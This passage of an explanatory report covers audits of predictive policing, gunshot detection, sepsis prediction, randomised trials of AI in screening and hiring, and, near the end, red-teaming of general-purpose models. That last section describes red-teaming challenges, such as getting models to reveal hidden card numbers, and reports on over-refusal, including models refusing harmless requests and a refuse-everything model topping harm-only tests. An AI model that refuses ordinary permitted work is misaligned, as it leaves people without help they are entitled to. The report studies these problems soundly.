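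The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that the police shut down LASER in 2019 and announced changes to PredPol that October, seven months after the review. They stopped using PredPol in April 2020. BuzzFeed News reported that the chief blamed the city's pandemic finances, not activists' concerns. That explanation was odd because the inspector general had found a year earlier that the department was getting the software free, although tracking and patrolling the boxes still cost money.

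### Gunshot alerts in Chicago and New York

ShotSpotter uses microphones to detect gunfire and alert the police, so auditors can compare each alert with what officers found at the scene. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) counted 50,176 alerts and found that 4,556 (9.1%) led to evidence of a gun crime, or 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. In New York, 13% of 940 alerts in June 2023 were confirmed shootings, according to Urgent Communications' *New York joins cities questioning ShotSpotter costs, benefits*. The company, SoundThinking, argues in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that an alert is itself evidence of gunfire. Gunfire can leave nothing for officers to find, but if every alert counts as proof of gunfire, no audit could identify a false one. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police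 Department's Oversight* (2024) found that the company had met its contractual targets, which concentrated on missed shootings. The targets therefore measured something like sensitivity (the share of shootings detected) and largely left out positive predictive value (the share of alerts that were real shootings). Both cities' audits mainly examined whether the system worked. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024. The New York police rejected the Comptroller's advice not to renew the contract without a more thorough evaluation, and the Comptroller later refused to register a renewal, citing procurement rules.

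### Predictive policing now

The R Street Institute concludes that predictive policing has largely receded as a separate product in the United States. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but said it hadn't bought the code that predicted crimes. SoundThinking now offers prediction as part of a wider set of police products, which will make it harder for outsiders to isolate and test the predictions.

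A few programmes ended because of harm. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office used an algorithm to pick likely offenders, some of them children, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes, often at night. In 2024 the office settled a lawsuit by paying four residents $105,000, admitting it had violated residents' constitutional rights and agreeing never to run such a programme again. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was founded, banned predictive policing in 2020. By contrast, Plainfield, Chicago and Los Angeles dropped their systems without establishing whether the predictions improved on what the police already knew.

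The R Street Institute sees more promise in risk terrain modelling, which predicts crime from features of a place such as vacant lots and bus stops. Evaluations in several cities found that crime fell when officials used it to choose where and how to intervene. In Newark, community groups turned city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces. Part of the benefit may come from interventions like these rather than from more accurate predictions.

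British police forces are still expanding their use of predictive policing tools. Amnesty International UK reported in *Automated Racism* (2025) that almost three-quarters of the country's forces had used some kind of predictive policing, mostly to forecast where crime would happen. In August 2025 the government announced £4 million for prototypes of an interactive crime map of England and Wales that would help police make these forecasts, and said it wanted the map running by 2030.

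### Epic's sepsis warnings

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delays in treating it can be fatal. The health records company Epic developed a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the risk is high.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. Epic had told customers to expect an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. At an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model's sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value was 12%.

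For every 1,000 hospital stays, the results looked like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| All | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Staff relying on the alerts would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis, and would still have missed 44 of the 66 cases. The model did better than chance, since its 181 alerts caught 22 cases and 181 patients picked at random would have included about 12. But without the model, a hospital would rely on its doctors' judgement, and only about five of the 22 correct alerts concerned patients whom doctors hadn't promptly given antibiotics. The benefit of the model would have had to come mostly from those five patients, and staff would also have had to deal with 159 false alarms.

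Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before this study appeared. Epic already supplied their records software, so they could switch the model on without buying a new product. The FDA hadn't cleared it, and the 2016 exemption for decision-support software had left the status of such tools unclear. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that raises sepsis alarms as an example of a device. Before that, no regulator had asked Epic to show how well the model worked, and each hospital had to decide whether to check.

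Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical approach and ignored the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. This answers only part of the criticism. Changing the alert threshold alters the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but it can't improve the AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds. Retraining the model on a hospital's own patients could improve the AUC.

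In 2022 Epic released a revised model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it. This was a reasonable response to the findings, but when each hospital trains its own version, a good result at one is weaker evidence that the model will work at another. Even the original model's performance varied widely between hospitals. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested it in nine hospitals of one network and found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73.

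### When the prediction changes the record

All these comparisons depend on records people made while doing their jobs. In policing, the records depend partly on where officers go. Suppose 100 drug sales take place every month in each of two neighbourhoods, but the police patrol the first more heavily and record 30 sales there and only 10 in the second. Software trained on those records will predict drug crime in the first neighbourhood. An auditor who checks the prediction against the next month's records will find that 75% of recorded sales took place there, although only half of all sales did. If the police then move more patrols to the first neighbourhood, the software will appear to improve.

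The R Street Institute describes a simulation in which researchers gave Oakland's drug-arrest records to an algorithm similar to PredPol's. The algorithm would have concentrated patrols in mostly Black neighbourhoods, where the police had made most of their past arrests. The problem is smaller for crimes that victims usually report themselves, such as car theft, but it doesn't disappear. The Markup cites a government survey in which only 41% of victims of violent crime said the crime was reported to the police. The recorded location can also be wrong. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the defence lawyers' association NACDL, reports that police in Hagerstown, Maryland, cancelled their prediction software in 2018 after a study found that crimes reported at a police station had skewed the results.

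Acting on a correct prediction can also make it look wrong. Suppose a hospital model raises 100 alerts, and 30 of those patients would develop sepsis without treatment. If doctors respond with early antibiotics and prevent 15 of the cases, the records will show 15 correct alerts and 85 false ones. The model's positive predictive value will appear to be 15% instead of 30%, and it will fall further as doctors prevent more cases.

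Doctors' actions can also make a model look more accurate than it is. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood test, and a model that uses the order as input may then raise the patient's score. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) examined this effect in Michigan records from 2018 to 2020. The original Epic model had an AUC of 0.87 across all scores from a patient's whole stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than guessing, with only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent accuracy therefore came from information that existed because a doctor was already worried.

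An organisation can avoid some of these problems by running a system silently, recording its predictions but showing them to nobody until the outcomes are known. Plainfield did something close to this by accident. The police ignored the software, so its predictions did not affect patrols, and the reporters could compare nearly all the predictions with the crimes that occurred.

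## Randomised trials of policing, medical and hiring systems

A silent run shows whether a system's predictions are right, but not whether anything improves when people act on them. Atlanta's police tried to find out in 2013 by using PredPol in two zones. According to the R Street Institute, crime fell by 8% and 9% there and rose in the zones without the software, so the department expanded it to the whole city. But the two zones may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the software. If crime there had been unusually high the year before, for example, it would probably have fallen anyway.

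In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the system. Suppose the call-centre company flips a coin for each applicant. Recruiters see the software's score if the coin lands heads and hire as they did before if it lands tails. With enough applicants, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody recorded. If the heads group produces more good employees, either the score helped or the difference was luck, and statisticians can calculate how often luck alone would produce a difference that large.

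A randomised trial gives evidence of effectiveness, the fifth sense of "it works". Its comparison group also supplies the baseline that nobody had for Plainfield's hit rate. Doctors who prevent sepsis can distort an accuracy score, but they don't distort a trial in the same way, because researchers count the cases of sepsis in each group instead of the correct alerts.

### Shreveport: predictive maps against ordinary maps

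Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran the first published randomised trial of predictive policing from June to December 2012. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood evaluated it for RAND in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). The department's own staff had built the model, so no vendor had a product at stake. The model estimated the chance of at least one property crime in each block-sized square over the next month. A map showed squares with a 40–60% chance in orange and those above 60% in red.

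The department grouped six districts by crime level and randomised within each group, so that three got predictive maps and three kept using ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both sets of districts had overtime money for special patrols, so the trial tested whether the predictive maps guided those patrols better than the ordinary ones.

Compared with the same months of 2011, property crimes fell by about 40 per district with the predictive maps and by about 24 with the ordinary ones. The difference of 16 crimes had a standard error of 54, so it could easily be due to chance. But the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. RAND calculated that it could reliably detect only a fall in crime of about 30% or more.

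The police also didn't carry out the plan as intended. Commanders never held the monthly meetings meant for agreeing on tactics, and overtime on the project fell from about 1,200 hours a month to just over 400. In two districts under the same command, crime fell by 35% relative to their comparison districts in the first four months, but rose relative to them in the last two months. RAND warns that crime in the two sets of districts had diverged just as much at times before the trial.

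The predictions may have added little. RAND's researchers rode along with officers who looked at new maps and said they already knew where the hot spots were.

### Los Angeles and Kent: an algorithm against crime analysts

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, tested an algorithm adapted from models of earthquake aftershocks. It gives every square on the map, 150 metres across, an expected rate of crime at time t:

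λ(t) = μ + Σ θωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's background rate, which the algorithm estimates from the past year. The sum adds a temporary increase for each earlier crime, which happened at time tᵢ. The average number of further crimes that follow from one crime is θ, and ω controls how fast the extra risk fades. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary at first raises the rate by 0.02 crimes a day, and a week later the increase is half that.

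In three divisions of the Los Angeles police, a crime analyst and the algorithm each marked 20 squares on a map for every shift. A random number then determined which map officers would receive for the next 24 hours. The maps looked alike, and officers didn't know there were two kinds. Because the researchers randomised days instead of districts, they had 510 units to compare, compared with six in Shreveport. The trial ran from November 2011 to January 2013.

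The researchers also measured accuracy in one of those divisions and two in Kent, England, using only days when officers didn't have the map being measured. The table shows the share of the relevant crimes that happened inside the marked squares.

| | Algorithm | Analyst | Random squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

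The algorithm clearly beat the analysts, but Mohler and colleagues report that the analysts did no better than a simple map of the past week's crimes. The algorithm's squares also moved very little. In Southwest, 97% were the same the next day and 62% a month later. A plain map of the past year's crimes might therefore have been nearly as accurate as the algorithm, but the simple maps in the accuracy comparison covered only three or seven days.

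The evidence that the algorithm reduced crime is weaker. The main result is a 7.4% reduction in crime "as a function of patrol time". The effect for the analysts' maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, describes the main result as 7.4% less crime per 1,000 minutes of patrol. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts* reports it as 4.3 fewer crimes a week at average patrol levels.

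The trial randomised which map officers received, but not how long they spent in the squares. Officers went there when they had spare time, which was probably more often on quiet days, and this could make the patrols look more effective than they were. The bias would affect both maps, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the 7.4% figure.

The published counts also allow a simpler comparison of total targeted crimes on algorithm days and analyst days. Foothill division had 346 on its 62 algorithm days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged about 8.7 a day with the algorithm and 8.9 with the analyst. The counts for Southwest leave out some analyst shifts. These differences are tiny, but counts this small could hide a real reduction of several per cent. If patrols deter thieves for more than a day, some of the algorithm's benefit would also show up on analyst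 days.

Five of the seven authors held stock in PredPol, and two of those five had founded it. The remaining two authors worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. US science and military research agencies helped fund the work. Randomising the days and hiding the difference between the maps protected the trial from some kinds of influence, but the authors still chose how to analyse the results. The R Street Institute mentions the conflict of interest but credits the software with reducing crime in Kent, where officers never received the maps.

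### Philadelphia: different responses to the same predictions

The Los Angeles police left tactics to the officers. In 2015 and 2016, Ratcliffe and seven colleagues (2020) tested different responses to predictions in Philadelphia. According to the Office of Justice Programs' *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, they randomly assigned 20 districts to four conditions. Some districts only told officers about the predicted areas at roll call. Others dedicated a marked car to those areas, and others an unmarked car with plain-clothes officers. The rest carried on as usual.

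Ratcliffe concludes that the marked cars appeared to reduce some property crime. The trial didn't show that unmarked cars worked, or that any of the responses reduced violence. It also didn't show that the software contributed to the apparent reduction in property crime, because no district sent a dedicated car to places officers had picked from experience.

Ratcliffe's team found that the small size of the predicted areas made it hard to detect effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% cut in crime, a trial needs about 1,500 crimes in the comparison group, even if the totals vary only by chance. Shreveport's three comparison districts had about 900 property crimes in seven months, and a few dozen small squares would have far fewer. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020) therefore ask whether anyone can design a predictive policing trial capable of showing an effect. A large multi-city trial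 probably could show one, but no single police department can run a trial like that.

### Racial differences in the Los Angeles arrests

The Los Angeles trial later served as a harm audit too. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared arrests on algorithm days with those on analyst days and found no significant difference in the racial and ethnic mix of the people arrested. Because the map officers used each day was chosen at random, a consistent difference would have been an effect of the map.

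Officers made more arrests in the squares chosen by the algorithm than in those chosen by the analysts. More crime happened there too, and after adjusting for that, the researchers found that arrests were lower or unchanged. Arrests per crime is a sensible measure for judging whether officers arrested people without good reason, but a resident of one of those squares might care more about the total number of arrests.

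If the analysts' maps already sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, an algorithm that did the same would show no difference. So the trial is evidence that the algorithm was no more biased than the existing practice, but not that either was fair. The trial's result is compatible with The Markup's finding that PredPol's predictions fell disproportionately on such neighbourhoods. Brantingham and Mohler founded PredPol, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

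Still, the extra audit needed only arrest records. Once an organisation has randomised the use of a system, it can compare burglaries with and without the system to see whether it works, and compare arrests to see whom it burdens. An impact ratio doesn't allow these comparisons, because it describes the people a tool selected but not who would have been selected without it.

### Breast screening in Sweden

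In the standard Swedish procedure, two radiologists read every breast scan. The MASAI trial tested software that helped decide whether each scan needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists find cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to one of the two procedures between April 2021 and December 2022.

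The first results showed that AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, and later results showed that it helped find 29% more cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). But finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients, since some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson therefore looked at interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one.

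| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | About 6.4 | About 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | About 80% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

(The approximate figures follow from the other published results.)

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes this as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, and ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, has publicised the same figure. But 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 correspond to only about 82 and 93 women. A rough calculation gives a 95% range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial's aim was to show that the AI procedure wasn't worse by more than a set margin, and it achieved that. With little more than half the reading work,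 this is a good result even if the true reduction is zero.

In the table, radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Many of the other extra cancers would presumably have turned up at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Researchers would need longer follow-up to learn how many fell into each group and whether fewer women die.

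A test on stored images, which can be enough for FDA clearance, could have measured how well the software spots tumours, but not how much work it saves or how radiologists respond when it flags something. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening that had reported results.

### AI job interviews in the Philippines

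The largest hiring trial, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), covered 70,884 applications for call centre jobs in the Philippines, of which 67,056 were eligible. PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff there for large American and European companies, received the applications from March to June 2025. The trial randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. All applicants then took a standard test, and a human recruiter reviewed each interview and decided whether to make an offer.

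| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to eight more people still in the job after a month, with a 95% range of about four to 12. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected AI interviews to be lower quality, and almost half expected lower retention.

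The gain came from hiring more people, not from hiring people who stayed longer once they started. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* says that among those who started work, people interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay, but that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never turned up. Among those who did start, 82% in both groups lasted a month.

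This result still favours the AI interviews. If recruiters had become more lenient, the extra employees would probably have left sooner. Instead, the human interviews seem to have led recruiters to reject some suitable people. Employers rarely learn about such mistakes, but the trial revealed them without anyone having to hire the rejected applicants.

One likely reason is that the AI interviews were more thorough, covering a median of nine topics against five. But the trial also separated interviewing from judging. Recruiters in the human group judged their own interviews, while those in the AI group judged conversations they hadn't taken part in. A human interviewer with a separate human judge might have produced some of the same improvement. Of the AI interviews, 5% ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical problems. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants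 are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews.

These results are about AI as an interviewer and don't show that software can score applicants well, because people did the scoring. A month is also a short time to judge an employee, even in an industry with very high turnover. In a version revised in September 2026, Jabarian and Henkel added that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

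The trial also produced some evidence about harm. In a survey, 3.3% of applicants in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% in the human group, but only 14% of those invited completed it. The firm knows applicants' sex, so it could also calculate an impact ratio for each type of interview.

A follow-up by Jabarian and Reshidi looked at the applicants in the original trial who could choose their interviewer. Of these, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who didn't. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* explains that the researchers used the data to model what happens if employers treat this choice as a sign of ability. In the model, employers hire more accurately and strong applicants gain, but weaker applicants do worse than if their interviewer had been assigned at random.

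### Who paid for the trials and who used them

No regulator required any of these trials. They happened because researchers found an organisation willing to randomise. The US Justice Department's research institute funded the Shreveport trial, and Gommers and colleagues list the Swedish Cancer Society, Sweden's regional cancer centres and the Swedish government as MASAI's funders. Jabarian had support from the University of Chicago, Google and the Swiss National Science Foundation. PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid post as PSG's chief AI economist.

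The trials varied widely in length. Jabarian and Henkel had results five months after the first application arrived, while MASAI took almost five years. Fieldwork in the policing trials lasted from seven months to a little over a year, and publication followed two or more years later.

Regulators have made little use of the results. Even after the Los Angeles trial, the city's own inspector general considered PredPol's effect an open question. New York City's hiring law gives an employer no benefit for a result like PSG's. In medicine, a maker that can get clearance with 300 stored images has little reason to pay for a trial with 100,000 women. This lack of incentive probably explains much of the shortage of trials, since the hiring study shows that a large trial can be quick when the organisation already records the outcomes.

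### Trials and software that changes every month

The most common objection is that trials are too slow. The MASAI trial began enrolling women in 2021 and its final results appeared in 2026, by which time any developer would have had years to improve its software. If a regulator required a new trial for every version, hospitals would be stuck using old versions.

A trial's length depends mostly on how soon the outcome can be seen, not on the software. Cancers take years to appear, while an employer can see within weeks who turned up for work. For slow outcomes, a developer could run the new version on the scans from the original trial. If it finds the cancers that the old version found and raises no more false alarms, the original result probably still applies. Those scans are well suited to this because the trial has already linked accuracy on them to what happened to the women screened.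 A version that changes how radiologists work would need new evidence.

Organisations can also build trials into normal use. In Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?*, Jabarian says PSG now uses randomised trials to introduce its own AI. A firm of PSG's size could keep giving human interviews to a random 10% of applicants. Each quarter, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a gain as large as the one in the original trial, and it would also notice if an update made the AI much worse. A company that hires 50 people a year couldn't do this alone, but its vendor could pool results from many customers.

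Another option is a staged roll-out, in which everyone eventually gets the system and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Montizaan, Özgül and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, used a company's staggered introduction of an AI tool to measure its effect on call-centre agents. The tool gave feedback to guide their training, and the agents handled calls 10% faster. The evidence is strongest when the order is random. If managers start with their keenest teams, evaluators may mistake the effect of the teams' enthusiasm for an effect of the system.

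### Ethical objections to randomising police patrols

A policing trial might leave some neighbourhoods with less protection and send extra patrols to others whose residents never agreed to them. Patients can usually refuse to join a medical trial, but residents cannot opt out when their area is marked for patrols.

A randomised policing trial doesn't have to leave the comparison group without patrols. Mohler and colleagues ruled that out for practical and ethical reasons, and on comparison days officers patrolled using the analysts' maps. Shreveport's comparison districts also kept their special patrols. If nobody knows which map is better, choosing between them at random doesn't knowingly put anyone at a disadvantage. When a department can afford a new system in only half of its districts, a lottery is arguably fairer than letting the chief choose.

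A serious objection to randomised trials of predictive policing is that extra patrols can lead to stops and arrests that residents didn't ask for. But police departments that skip the trial usually deploy the system anyway. Atlanta extended PredPol to the whole city after a pilot that couldn't show whether the system worked. A trial can limit the burden on residents if the department records stops and arrests by race from the start and agrees in advance on which results would end the trial.

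Some programmes shouldn't be trialled. A randomised trial of the home visits in Pasco County could have shown whether they reduced crime, but the visits would still have been unlawful.

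## Red-teaming and other harm tests of general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has many uses, so no single trial can show whether it works. Regulators and government institutes mostly test these models for harm instead, and their best-known method is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

By the 1960s, the US military was using the term "red team" for a group that played the part of the Soviet Union. Such a team checks whether a plan would work against an opponent, which is a test of function. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises today's AI red teams for focusing much more narrowly on technical weaknesses in models.

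### How an exercise works

Most exercises have roughly these steps:

1. The organiser decides what to test. This might be a bare model or a finished product with its own filters, and a result for one may not hold for the other.
2. It recruits testers, who can be specialists in a field such as medicine or national security, members of the public, or other AI models.
3. It lists the harms to look for, or asks testers to find whatever they can.
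4. The testers try to make the system produce those harms, usually within a time limit.
5. Human or AI judges decide which attempts succeeded. The share that did is called the attack success rate.
6. The organiser reports the results, and the developer changes the model or its filters and, ideally, tests again.

A large public red-teaming exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 2,200 people tested eight models in 50-minute slots. The 21 challenges included getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or to claim to be a licensed therapist. Judges accepted about half of the submissions. Because participants didn't submit every attempt, that share doesn't measure how often the models failed.

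### Red-teaming in policy

The White House had announced the DEF CON exercise in May 2023. That October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that mentioned red-teaming eight times, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). The order told federal agencies to write guidelines for red-teaming and required developers of the most powerful models to share their results with the government. Its definition of red-teaming covered a system's "limitations" as well as harmful outputs, so a red team could have reported that a model was bad at arithmetic. But the order did not require developers to show that their models were good at anything, and none of the DEF CON challenges tested for this. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

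The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a way to comply. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the code calls for red-teaming and simulations to assess "systemic risks". The tests must be reproducible and help the developer decide whether a risk is acceptable. The European Commission says this part of the code concerns only a small number of companies. These companies can follow it without showing that their models do any ordinary task well.

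California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people. When they release a new model, they must summarise those assessments and state the model's intended uses, but they don't have to provide evidence that it is useful for those purposes.

Government institutes do some of the testing themselves. By May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The evaluations focus on capabilities and risks relevant to national security, and developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards so that testers can see what the model itself can do. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models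 for two years in areas such as cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and influence on people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Neither programme certifies that a model is useful for a particular job.

The American results have become harder to see. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported in June that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out a new executive order. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says the order sets up classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary scheme that gives the government early access to some models. The administration finalised the scheme in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework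 for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to give key documents about the scheme to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

By November, the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence but had no permanent leader (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the*, 2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Outsiders therefore can't check even the harm tests, let alone find out whether the government has learned anything about the models' usefulness.

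### What the critics found

Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, five at large developers and one at DEF CON, and found that they had little in common. Some had a precise aim, such as finding risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, but two developers reported six or seven months of testing before release. Some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so a long list of their successes may contain the same problem many times.

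Feffer and colleagues reviewed public reports of six red-teaming exercises. All six exercises found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model, and only three led to published examples of the harmful behaviour. The developers may have fixed everything serious, or the red teams may have had no power to stop a release. Outsiders often can't tell which, because the developers gave few details of their fixes. Feffer and colleagues conclude that treating red-teaming as an answer to every possible risk "verges on security theater". Companies may have done more in private than they reported, and they may do more now, since developers have replaced the models in the review.

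They also reviewed 104 research papers. Of these, 69 covered only risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 covered only harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaking private data. Friedler and colleagues argue that red-teaming works best when everyone can agree that the testers have found a flaw, and badly when the result is contested. Testers who obtain a credit card number have clearly succeeded, but a judge can't settle whether an answer is "fair" in the same way. Much of the research therefore applied red-teaming where its results are hardest to interpret.

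Red-teaming is still useful, because in all six exercises it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that an exercise can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that there are none. A team may find nothing because it ran out of time.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

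Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how red-teamers could succeed in 46% of attacks on one model and 60% of attacks on another even if the two models are equally safe.

Say the testers make 1,000 attempts on each model, and 500 really succeed on each. An AI judge then scores the answers, and it is right 80% of the time for both models. But it makes different kinds of mistakes:

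| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes that the judge counts | 380 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Failures that the judge counts as successes | 80 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

In general, if α is the true success rate, the reported rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. An overall accuracy figure for the judge doesn't solve the problem, because it was the same for both models here. Researchers would have to measure both error rates separately for every model they compare, which they rarely do. The problem has occurred in practice: one group noticed that its judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, and rarely made that mistake with other models.

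Studies also differ in what they count as a success. In one comparison, one attack method had a success rate of 89% and another had 31%. But the first counted as successful if any of 392 attempts produced a harmful answer, while the second was scored on a single answer, so the two rates measure different things. A request with a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer on each attempt has about a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 attempts (1 − 0.99³⁹²). Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code, so readers may not notice the mismatch.

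The third problem is that some test questions are harmless. One study used 160 supposedly harmful prompts, based on the usage policies of large AI companies. Some asked things like how subscriptions to adult websites work, which no reasonable reading of those policies forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten prompts about politics, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and seven were borderline. A model that answered the harmless questions would have looked more dangerous than one that refused them.

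### A model that refuses everything

A model can get a perfect score on a test that measures only harm by refusing every request. Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests and 800 harmless ones to three models. The first refuses everything, the second refuses anything that contains an alarming word, and the third tries to work out what the user wants.

| | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
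|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 of 200 (0%) | 800 of 800 (100%) |
| Refuses alarming words | 4 of 200 (2%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Considers the meaning | 10 of 200 (5%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |

A regulator who saw only the first column would rank the useless model first. A regulator who saw both would have to choose between the other two by judging how bad the harms are. Six extra harmful answers might outweigh 144 needless refusals if they explained how to make a weapon, but wouldn't if they were rude jokes.

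Researchers call the errors in the second column over-refusal. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example of a model that won't explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. Feffer and colleagues mention one that wouldn't help with buying a can of Coke.

XSTest, one of the first tests of whether models refuse harmless requests, contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answered everything would get full marks. In 2023, XSTest found that Meta's Llama 2 completely refused 38% of the harmless prompts. OR-Bench applies the same idea on a larger scale, with about 80,000 prompts written by AI. It found that models that refused more of the harmful requests usually refused more of the harmless ones too.

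Llama 2 is long obsolete, so its score is weak evidence about current models. Some developers now publish how often a new model refuses harmless requests, but researchers were still working on the problem in 2025 and 2026. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced tests that include longer conversations. In one of its examples, a model helped with a language lesson for a while and then refused a safe request. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures over-refusal and harmful answers together, as any harm audit should, across several tests and model families.

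Even so, an over-refusal test checks whether the model tries to answer, not whether the answer is any good, so it isn't a function audit. A model that refused every harmful request and gave irrelevant answers to all the others would do very well in both columns of the table.

### "Harm tests already measure capability"

Defenders of current practice can reply that the most serious harm tests do check whether a model works, because the danger they test for comes from the model being too capable. For example, testers who want to know whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon have to measure how good it is at chemistry, since a model that is hopeless at chemistry won't help.

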